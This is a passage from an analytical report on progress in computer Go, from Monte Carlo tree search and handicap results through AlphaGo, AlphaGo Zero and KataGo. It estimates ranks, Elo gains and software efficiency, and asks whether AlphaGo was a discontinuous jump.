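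RAVE counts accumulate quickly but are biased, since a move that works later may fail now. RAVE blends them with the ordinary counts and gives them less weight as the ordinary counts grow. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) uses the weight √(b/(3n + b)) with b = 3,000, where n is the number of visits to the position. The RAVE counts have full weight in a new position, half after 3,000 visits and 30% after 10,000. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* calls RAVE a significant improvement over UCT for Go.

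In Dailey's 2008 test, MoGo matched FatMan using one-sixteenth as many playouts, which gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge could help.

The other way to improve was to run more playouts. Separate processors can simulate separate games, so programs began to benefit from growing computing power again. In August 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each, beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8 dan, with nine handicap stones. A month later Crazy Stone, running on only eight cores, beat Kaori Aoba, a professional 4 dan, with eight. Kim was stronger than Aoba by a little more than one stone, so the two wins imply about the same playing strength, although MoGo had 400 times as many cores. One game each proves little, but the result fits the poor scaling on clusters that Baudiš and Gailly measured for Pachi.

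### Wins against professionals and ranks on KGS

Wedd converted such games into ranks for his graphs. He counted a professional 1 dan as an amateur 6⅓ dan, added a third of a stone for each further professional grade, and counted a handicap of n stones as n − ½. Manso's thesis uses a slightly different rule. As an illustration, the last column of the table applies Wedd's rule to show the rank at which the program would have had an even chance in each game it won.

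| Date | Program and hardware | Opponent | Stones | Implied rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath | Three amateur 5 dans | 17 | 12 to 13 kyu |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainees, about 6 dan | 11 | 5 to 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo, 3,200 cores | Myungwan Kim, professional 8 dan | 9 | 1 kyu |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 7 | 1 dan |
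| November 2010 | Zen, 26 cores | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 6 | 2 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen, 26 cores | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 | 3 to 4 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen, 22 cores | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5 to 6 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5 to 6 dan |

From August 2008 to March 2012 the implied rank rose by a little over five grades, or 1.5 a year. The entries are noisy. In February 2009 MoGo won one of four games with a seven-stone handicap against the 9 dan Chun-Hsun Chou, which would put it at 2 to 3 dan, above Zen's entry for late 2010. The professionals also may not have tried equally hard, and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says nobody knows how seriously they took these exhibition games.

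Aoba's games come closest to a controlled comparison, since she faced the leading programs four times. She lost giving eight stones in September 2008 and seven that December. In November 2009 she beat Zen giving six, though the audience had expected Zen to win, and a year later she lost to it at the same handicap. The handicap at which programs beat her therefore fell by two stones in 26 months, a slower pace than the table as a whole suggests.

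Programs also played thousands of games against ordinary players on KGS, where a rank depends on many results instead of one. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen's account at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Another Zen account reached 6 dan in March 2012, according to the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), and had won 7 of its 14 rated games at that level. Going from 1 dan to 6 dan in about three years is a gain of about 1.7 ranks a year. Grace, who followed a single Zen account from its first rated games, put the pace at close to one rank a year.

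Matches without a handicap also show progress. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 to settle a bet. He lost 3–1 to Zen on the same terms in January 2012.

The KGS ranks allow a rough estimate of gains in software efficiency. At 226 Elo points per rank, the KGS figure for strong players, five ranks are worth 1,130 points. In 2009 Zen played public games on a machine with eight cores at 2.26 GHz, and by late 2012 its KGS accounts ran on 30 cores at 4 GHz, which is 6.6 times the raw speed. At 334 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the faster hardware explains about 275 points. The other 855 points correspond to a 360-fold gain in efficiency, or about sevenfold a year. Using Grace's figure of one rank a year instead gives about 2.5-fold a year. Both estimates assume that the KGS accounts used the public-game hardware in 2009, and the 334-point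 figure was measured on weaker programs. Even the lower estimate is slightly above the range of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year from Grace's longer record.

### The slowdown after 2012

In a March 2012 poll attached to *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters thought a program would hold a steady 7 dan on KGS within two years. Zen did not reach 7 dan until January 2016, and then only briefly, after its author had reportedly added the neural networks that several teams had begun to try in 2014.

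The handicap record stalled as well. After Zen's win over Takemiya, no program beat a 9 dan professional on the full-size board with fewer than four stones until March 2016. That month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, and Zen later beat Koichi Kobayashi with three stones. (The British Go Association lists a three-stone win over a "top professional" in June 2013, but computer-go.info gives the opponent's rank as 9 dan on Tygem, an online server, which is not a professional rank.) Programs did not always win with four stones either. In exhibition games in both March 2013 and March 2014, Crazy Stone won with four stones and Zen lost. In November 2015 DolBaram lost to the professional 7 dan Lian Xiao with four stones and with five, and won only with six.

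In matches without a handicap, Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had won the German championship many times, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. Even on 9 by 9 boards, where there are far fewer positions to search, three professionals won all six of their games against Zen in November 2012.

Part of the stall comes from measuring progress in ranks, because higher ranks take more Elo points to gain. But this can't be the main reason. A rank at the top of the amateur range is worth about 250 Elo points, and Zen gained about 380 points a year between 2009 and 2012. At that pace it would have reached the next rank in eight months, but it took almost four years.

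Diminishing returns to hardware fit the record better, since doubling the playouts added fewer points to strong programs than to middling ones. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* (2016) described the result as "a new wall" and argued that even a supercomputer running a refined Crazy Stone would not have challenged a world-class player. Programmers had also made most of the quickly found refinements by 2008, but that explanation is harder to check because nobody held the hardware fixed and compared one year's software with the next.

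### Whether Monte Carlo tree search was itself a jump

Monte Carlo tree search replaced the core method of Go programs, and *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* calls it a revolution in computer game playing. But a paradigm jump, as defined here, also requires a gain far above the earlier trend, and the programs' ranks do not show one.

By Wedd's conversion, programs gained seven ranks between 1991 and 1997, slightly more than one a year. At one rank a year from then on, they would have reached 6 dan by August 2008. MoGo's win over Kim, two years after the breakthrough and on a supercomputer, implies a rank of about 1 kyu. By March 2012 Zen was still about four ranks below the level that pace would have reached. Measured in ranks, the new method seems to have ended a stagnant decade and brought four years of progress at or somewhat above the old pace. This is why Grace could describe three decades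 of progress as about a stone a year without singling out 2006.

The Ing results probably overstate the old programs' strength. If Many Faces of Go could lose with a 29-stone handicap to an opponent who knew the program, its strength against such players was nearer 24 kyu than 6 kyu. Wedd notes that programs based on random playouts are harder to exploit because they do not reliably repeat their mistakes. Against opponents who prepare, the gain from the new method was larger than the table shows.

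The hand-written programs had almost stopped gaining from faster machines, so no realistic amount of computing power would have brought HandTalk to the level of Zen. If software efficiency is measured by how much faster the old program would have to run to match the new one, the gain is enormous or infinite. An efficiency series that begins in the 1990s therefore has two breaks, one at 2006 and one at AlphaGo, while a series of ranks shows only a change of slope at 2006. Estimates of r use efficiency, so they have to treat 2006 as a break. From 2008 to 2015, between the two breaks, the leading programs all used the same basic method and could still gain from faster machines.

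### What forecasters made of the trend

In 2011 Yamashita, whose program Aya by then also used Monte Carlo search, extrapolated recent progress and predicted that programs would pass the best human players in four years. The figures in the table give about the same date. In August 2011 Zen stood at 3.5 dan on Wedd's scale, on which a professional 9 dan counts as 9. At 1.5 ranks a year, Zen would gain the remaining 5.5 ranks in 3.7 years, by spring 2015. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, it would take until early 2017.

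Other guesses were much longer. A player in the 2011 forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* called the bots' progress "stunning" but still thought better-than-human play was maybe ten years away. Coulom, a leading researcher in the field, also guessed another ten years when *Wired* asked him in 2014. The strongest programs were then 5.5 dan, so his guess implied a gain of a third of a rank a year, which was slower than the progress from 2008 to 2012 but faster than that of the two years before he spoke.

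Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, defended those who had extrapolated from past progress. He pointed out that nobody had surveyed expert opinion properly and that some experts had expected much faster progress. In early 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work on a near-perfect poker program, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage considers Yamashita's forecast off by only one year and argues that formal extrapolations generally beat expert intuition.

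He also concedes that Yamashita would probably have revised his date because of the slowdown if he had repeated the exercise around 2015, and the table shows by how much. A line through the wins of August 2008 and March 2015 rises by 0.8 ranks a year and reaches a professional 9 dan in mid-2019. A line through the wins of 2012 and 2015 is flat and never reaches that level. Yamashita's date was nearly right because programmers replaced the method whose progress he had extrapolated, after that progress had stalled.

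## AlphaGo and the size of the jump

The method that ended the stall came from image recognition. A convolutional neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which detects small patterns in the output of the layer below. Between 2012 and 2014, deeper convolutional networks cut the error rate on a leading image test from 15.3% to 7.0%. Such a network can process a Go board much as it does a small picture, so a large part of AlphaGo's method was a spillover from computer vision.

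### Networks that predict moves

Researchers first trained such networks to guess which move a strong human player had made in a given position. Go programs already had cruder move predictors. Crazy Stone's was right about 35% of the time, and the best published one about 41%.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network for about four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). It correctly predicted 44.4% of moves in games from the KGS server and 41.1% in professional games. They hid the previous moves from the network because it might otherwise have learned only to play near the last stone. The network then played full games without looking ahead, choosing the move it rated most likely each turn. It beat the hand-written program GNU Go in 86% of games and the Monte Carlo program Fuego in 12%. Clark and Storkey estimated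 its strength at 4 to 5 kyu.

In the same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported a twelve-layer network that correctly predicted 55.2% of expert moves. The group included two DeepMind researchers. One co-author, a 6 dan amateur, guessed 52% of a sample. The network beat GNU Go in 97% of games. It was about level with Pachi at 10,000 playouts per move, but won only 11% of games against Pachi at 100,000.

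Maddison and colleagues also combined the network with a search. The network took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, and the search created new positions much faster, so they let the search continue and used the network's output whenever it arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

A year later Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University built darkforest, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). They trained it for about two weeks on four GPUs to predict the next three moves instead of one. This raised accuracy by only two percentage points, to about 57%, but their best version won 73% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts. It held a 3 dan rank on KGS without any search. Its weakness was local fighting, where one missed move can lose a large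 group of stones.

Adding a tree search and 44 GPUs brought Darkforest to a stable 5 dan, close to Zen and Crazy Stone. A version with 64 GPUs came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu say that it would have come first if a time management bug had not made it lose a game it was winning against Zen.

The results against Pachi show how far this line of work had come without AlphaGo. Playing without search, the 2014 network won 11% of its games, a deficit of 363 Elo points. Darkforest's network won 73%, a lead of 169 points, and AlphaGo's best network won 85%, a lead of 301. Darkforest had therefore covered 532 of the 664 points between the 2014 network and AlphaGo's. The comparison is rough because the test conditions were similar but not identical.

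### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

All four members of the 2014 group also worked on AlphaGo. The program still uses Monte Carlo tree search, but neural networks suggest which moves to examine and help judge who is winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes four components, which the team trained one after another.

AlphaGo's first component is a policy network with 13 layers, which gives a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan, which took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. Its accuracy at predicting human moves is usually quoted as 57.0%, but that figure is for a larger network that averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The larger network took 55 milliseconds per position, and AlphaGo won only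 5% of games with it against the normal version. The network used in play predicted 55.4% of moves correctly and took about 5 milliseconds. Darkforest's accuracy was slightly higher, so better prediction of human moves can't explain AlphaGo's lead.

The second is a fast policy for the playouts. It uses only small patterns of stones and is right just 24.2% of the time, but it picks a move in 2 microseconds.

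For the third, DeepMind copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since training against only the latest version might have taught it tricks that work on one opponent. After each game the training rule changed the network's weights ρ in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ

for every move a that it had made in a position s. Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave the move, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Moves from won games became more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After about 1.3 million games, which took one day, the copy beat the original more than 80% of the time.

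The fourth, the value network, evaluates a position once to estimate which side will win. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Consecutive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out the position many times with the self-play network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

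These training runs add up to about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the computing used to generate the 30 million games. Training Darkforest took about 56 GPU-days. Software efficiency, as defined for r, counts only the computing power a program uses while it plays, so it excludes the computing used for training.

### How the search uses the networks

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo follows the move a with the highest value of

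Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average result, on a scale from −1 to +1, of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations through the move, and the sum is the total for all moves in the position. DeepMind set the constant c to 5.

Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. A move with a probability of 0.20 and 39 visits gets a bonus of 5 × 0.20 × 10/40 = 0.25. A move with a probability of 0.01 and one visit gets the same bonus, 5 × 0.01 × 10/2 = 0.25. If both moves have done equally well, the search ranks them equally, so it spreads its visits in proportion to the network's probabilities until the moves' results differ. UCT, the older rule, tries every move at least once, but AlphaGo may never try a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

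Darkforest used its network more crudely. Its search considered only the network's top three to five moves and applied ordinary UCT to them, without using the probabilities the network gave them. If the network left out the one move that saved a group, the search could not find it.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judges the position twice. The value network gives an estimate v, and a playout with the fast policy gives a result z. The program combines them as

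V = (1 − λ) v + λ z

with λ = 0.5, and adds V to the averages of all the moves along the path. It adds a new position to the tree only after about 40 visits, so it doesn't spend network time on positions that the search soon abandons. At the end it plays the move with the most visits.

The search takes its move probabilities from the network that imitates people, although the self-play network is the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search alternatives to explore, while self-play teaches a network to concentrate on one move. Games played by the self-play network worked better for training the value network.

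### Ratings against other programs

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the leading programs, allowing each about five seconds per move. Each program except the cluster version of AlphaGo ran on a single machine, in the best configuration it supported. DeepMind anchored the rating scale to the published rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, which was 2908.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Best KGS rank | Elo |
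|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,202 | 176 | – | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | – | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 6 dan | 1929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 6 dan | 1888 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 2 dan | 1298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | – | 1148 |
| GNU Go | 1 | – | 5 kyu | 431 |

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other programs. This shows that it was much stronger, but gives little indication of how much. Its results against Crazy Stone alone are consistent with any lead above about 600 points. The estimated lead of 961 points comes indirectly, from weakened versions of AlphaGo that lost some games to Crazy Stone and some to the full program. Because the estimate relies partly on games between versions of AlphaGo, self-play could have inflated it.

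The handicap games provide a check on AlphaGo's lead that doesn't depend on games between its own versions. Crazy Stone took four handicap stones, which under the tournament's rules were worth three free moves, or about three ranks, and AlphaGo still won 77% of the games. That score corresponds to another 210 rating points, and Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with one rank on KGS. The total lead is therefore about 3.9 ranks, against 4.2 from the ratings. The same calculation for Zen gives 4.4 ranks both ways, so the lead seems to be real.

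### Tests with parts removed

DeepMind also entered versions of AlphaGo that lacked one or more parts. They ran on the same machine with the same time per move.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
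| Playouts only | 1457 |

Without its policy and value networks, AlphaGo was an ordinary Monte Carlo program, 472 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone. Adding the policy network raised its rating by 959 points, and adding the value network as well raised it by another 474.

About half of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone came from combining a policy network with playouts, which others had already tried. Maddison and colleagues did so in 2014, and darkforest did in 2015. DeepMind's version of that combination was 487 points, or about two ranks, ahead of Crazy Stone. The other half of the lead came from the value network, which neither predecessor had.

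Differences of 100 or 200 Elo points between versions aren't very reliable. The version without the value network was rated 239 points above the one without playouts, but it won only 61% of their games against each other, which corresponds to a gap of 78 points. Elo assumes that one rating per player is enough to predict results, which doesn't quite hold for programs with different weaknesses.

### From one GPU to 280

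A further series of tests varied the hardware, with two seconds per move.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The second GPU added 557 points. With only one, the policy and value networks had to share a chip, and the search probably spent much of its time waiting for them. After that the gains shrank quickly. Going from eight GPUs to 176, with 25 times the CPUs, added 250 points, or about 180 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is well below the 246 and 334 measured on earlier programs, and is consistent with the flattening Grace found at the top of the range.

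### How much came from software

The cluster version of AlphaGo was 1,211 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. On one machine, AlphaGo was still 961 points stronger, so the extra machines account for 250 points, or about a fifth of the gap. The public record of matches doesn't separate the effect of hardware in this way. The graph of program strength on computer-go.info comes with a warning that it includes both a November 2014 event where the programs ran on two-core laptops and AlphaGo's match on 1,202 CPUs.

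AlphaGo's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone is equivalent to a 750-fold gain in efficiency if a tenfold increase in computing power adds 334 Elo points, and to an 8,100-fold gain if it adds 246. Both figures are illustrations, and both treat the two machines as equal. In fact, AlphaGo had 50% more CPUs and eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone could not use GPUs. If the extra chips gave AlphaGo ten times the raw computing power, the gains fall to 75-fold and 810-fold. An analyst could argue that making GPUs useful for Go was itself a software advance, in which case the larger figures would stand.

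Comparing programs on one machine avoids an error that comes from starting with the cluster's 1,211 points and dividing out the hardware. At the two slopes, 1,211 points correspond to 4,200-fold and 84,000-fold gains, and dividing by 25 for the larger machine leaves about 170-fold and 3,300-fold. These figures are less than half of those from the single machine because the slopes come from weaker programs and overestimate how many points the cluster added.

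The efficiency gain can also be measured by slowing AlphaGo down, using DeepMind's tests. Cutting AlphaGo from eight GPUs to one lowered its rating by 709 points, about three quarters of its lead over Crazy Stone. At that rate, a cut of about 17-fold would have removed the whole lead. This figure is rough, because the two tournaments used different time limits and the CPUs stayed the same, but it is far below 750. The two figures differ because AlphaGo with one GPU could run too few network evaluations, while Crazy Stone improved only slowly with extra speed. An estimate of r for these years depends heavily on which figure goes into A.

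### The jump in years

A method for measuring sudden progress comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It counts how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain and subtracts the years that actually passed:

J = G/g − t

G is the gain over the previous data point, g is the earlier rate of progress per year, and t is the time since that point. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial at ten years and large at a hundred.

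AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applied the same method to yearly ratings of the best chess programs and found that the largest jump, in 2008, was about four years. So a jump of four years can happen in a field with otherwise regular progress. A gain in Go counts as a paradigm jump here if it comes from replacing the core method and J is above four years, with g set to the average rate over the replaced method's own record. The threshold is a judgement, and it is looser than AI Impacts' ten years.

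The simplest way to convert AlphaGo's lead into years of progress is to divide it by the long-run average of 84 points a year from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, which gives 11 years for the single machine and 14 for the cluster. Both figures are too high because the 84 points are on the European scale, where one rank spans less than half as many points as on DeepMind's. The average already includes AlphaGo and its successor.

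AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone is better measured in ranks. It was 4.2 ranks on one machine and 5.3 on the cluster. The tournament opponents were the latest versions available, so t is close to zero.

Zen, one of the last neural programs before AlphaGo's publication, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, which reduces AlphaGo's lead by one rank. Darkforest, another of these programs, does not reduce the lead, because its rank of 5 dan was below Crazy Stone's best.

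| Earlier trend | Ranks a year | One machine | Cluster | One machine, against neural Zen | Cluster, against neural Zen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decades | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| August 2008 to March 2015 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| March 2012 to January 2016 | 0.26 | – | – | 12 | 16 |

The last four columns are in years. The definition requires the record of Monte Carlo tree search from 2008 to 2015, and by that measure AlphaGo was a paradigm jump of five to seven years. Compared with neural Zen, AlphaGo on a single machine falls right on the threshold. The last row assumes that Zen's progress from 6 to 7 dan was typical of the old method. Programs without neural networks made no progress in those years, so measured at their rate the jump would have no finite size.

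AlphaGo is less impressive when compared with the long-run trend. Zen had already reached 6 dan in March 2012, and measuring t from then takes 3.6 years off every figure in the first three rows. At one rank a year, that leaves 0.6 years for the single machine and 1.7 for the cluster, so most of the jump made up for the stall.

Estimating r requires comparing software gains only. The upper estimate for software's share of the gains in the long record is 129 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo's 961 points on one machine equal 7.4 years of software progress, or 5.7 years when measured against neural Zen. Adjusting for the GPUs would again lower these figures.

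### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and the human range

In October 2015 the cluster version of AlphaGo played ten games against Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It also won three of the five informal games, in which players had only about 30 seconds per move. Winning eight games in ten corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, close to the 232-point lead in the tournament ratings. AlphaGo's rating relative to human players therefore rested on ten games against one person.

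In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates that it used at least 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, counting 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 of Google's own neural network chips. More processors probably explain little of AlphaGo's improvement since it beat Fan Hui in October 2015. In DeepMind's tests, going from 176 GPUs to 280 added only 28 Elo points, while gennan's conversion puts the version that beat Lee five ranks above the earlier one. Google's chips may have helped, but most of the difference must have come from better networks and training.

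Even then nobody could be sure that a program was stronger than every human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates that certainty to 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, but three games are too few to settle who was better. In October DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie had faced. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half.

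Programs passed the level of a human beginner some time before 1987, so by Grace's estimate they took over 30 years to cross the human range. At least 25 of those years had passed when Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012. The strongest programs without neural networks were still at that level when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

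## Progress after the jump: AlphaGo Zero, its copies and KataGo

DeepMind's programs kept improving after the match against Lee Sedol. In January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie. In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published the design of AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. It learned from games against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules.

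### One network trained on its own searches

AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that does both:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is a position, p is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v is an estimate of the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 to +1. The network receives only the stones on the board now and over the previous seven moves, and the colour to play. AlphaGo's networks also received features designed by hand.

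The search chooses moves in the tree by nearly the same rule as AlphaGo's but plays no random games. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the search adds it to the tree immediately.

Training begins with random weights and repeats three steps, which run in parallel on different machines:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. For each position the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
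2. A training program adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
3. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over as the best network.

The adjustments in step 2 lower a loss function, a number that is larger the further the network is from its targets:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖w‖²

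The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visits. The third, with c set to 0.0001, keeps the weights w small so that the network does not memorise its training games.

If the network gives a move a probability of 0.10, but the search rates the move highly and sends 640 of its 1,600 simulations through it, the training target for that move is 0.40. Training therefore raises the network's estimate. The next search starts from this better estimate and can explore good lines more deeply. Because the search is nearly always stronger than the network alone, training on its results can keep improving the network.

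AlphaGo's self-play gave a much weaker training signal than AlphaGo Zero's because it made every move in a won game more likely, including the bad ones. A search that proposes a better move at every turn removes the need to work out which moves won the game, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*.

DeepMind's first training run of AlphaGo Zero took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's neural network chips (TPUs), and its opponent used 48.

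Silver and colleagues also tested the value of human games by training a network of the same design to imitate the moves in KGS games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54% against 49%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Another test separated the effect of the network's design from that of the training method. DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million self-play games. Using residual connections instead of AlphaGo's plain layers added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Residual connections came from image recognition, so part of this gain was again a spillover. The ratings come from games between these closely related players, which probably inflates both numbers.

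### Ratings of the four versions

DeepMind rated its programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. The date for AlphaGo Zero is that of publication.

| Version | Date | Playing hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

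AlphaGo Zero's network also played without search, evaluating each position once and choosing the move it gave the highest probability. Its rating this way was 3055, only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the processors' rated power fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for the two later versions. They attribute the drop to better hardware at first and better algorithms later.

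The upper half of this scale has almost no connection to human players. DeepMind included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because what Silver and colleagues call "self-play bias" would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high, but the ratings of Master and Zero depend on games between versions of AlphaGo. The 327-point gap between those two is consistent with their match, in which Zero won 89 of 100 games, a result that corresponds to a lead of 363 points. The 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master is harder to check, because at that distance the weaker program should win about one game in 630.

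DeepMind then applied the method to other games with AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, from 5,000 TPUs working for several days. MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) is not given the rules for its search. Its network learns to predict what follows from each move, and the search uses those predictions. Both programs did more to extend the method to new problems than to advance computer Go.

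### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

Several groups outside DeepMind rebuilt AlphaGo Zero from its published description. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) argues that nobody had copied the first AlphaGo because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it needed a large collection of expert games. That can't be the whole explanation, since Clark and Storkey, like the Darkforest team, had trained on such games before AlphaGo appeared.

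Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, and beat top human players 20–0. Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto led, relied on volunteers who donated GPU time over several years. The Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network.

These projects showed that other groups could make the method work, but it still required a lot of computation. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, reduced the amount needed with his program KataGo. In June 2019 it overtook ELF's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less computation than ELF had used. Wu found the same factor when he compared the number of network evaluations in self-play, weighted by network size. By that measure KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, although bugs had slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela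 Zero's run.

### Where KataGo's savings came from

Wu repeated the first two days of training with one improvement removed at a time. The ratings in this table are for networks trained with the same amount of self-play computing. The last column shows how many times as much training a run without the improvement needs to reach the same strength.

| Improvement removed | Elo | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
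| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Varying the length of searches | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and pruned targets | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55 |

Varying the length of searches settles a conflict between the network's two tasks. Each game yields only one result, so learning to judge positions takes many games, which calls for short searches. Learning to choose moves takes long searches, because a short one hardly departs from the network's first guess. KataGo made a full search of 600 playouts on a quarter of its turns and a quick one of 100 on the rest, and trained only on the turns with full searches. That averages 225 playouts a turn. (In programs of this kind a playout is one pass down the tree, with no random game at the end.)

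Forced playouts help KataGo find good moves that look bad at first. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position so that the search tries unusual moves, but it can drop a move after one poor evaluation. KataGo guarantees each move it has tried a minimum of √(2PN) playouts, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of playouts across all moves. With a probability of 0.01 and 600 total playouts, the minimum is three or four. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo removes the extra playouts before using the playout counts as a training target.

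Global pooling gives the network a summary of the whole board, which matters because a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another. An ordinary convolutional layer covers only a small neighbourhood. Similar designs already existed in image recognition. Wu borrowed from Darkforest the idea of predicting the opponent's next move, which that program had used in learning to imitate human games.

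KataGo's largest single gain came from predicting who will own each point at the end of the game. The result alone doesn't show which part of the board a network evaluated wrongly, but a target for every point does. KataGo's Go-specific inputs include ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn these early, but AlphaGo Zero did so only late in its training.

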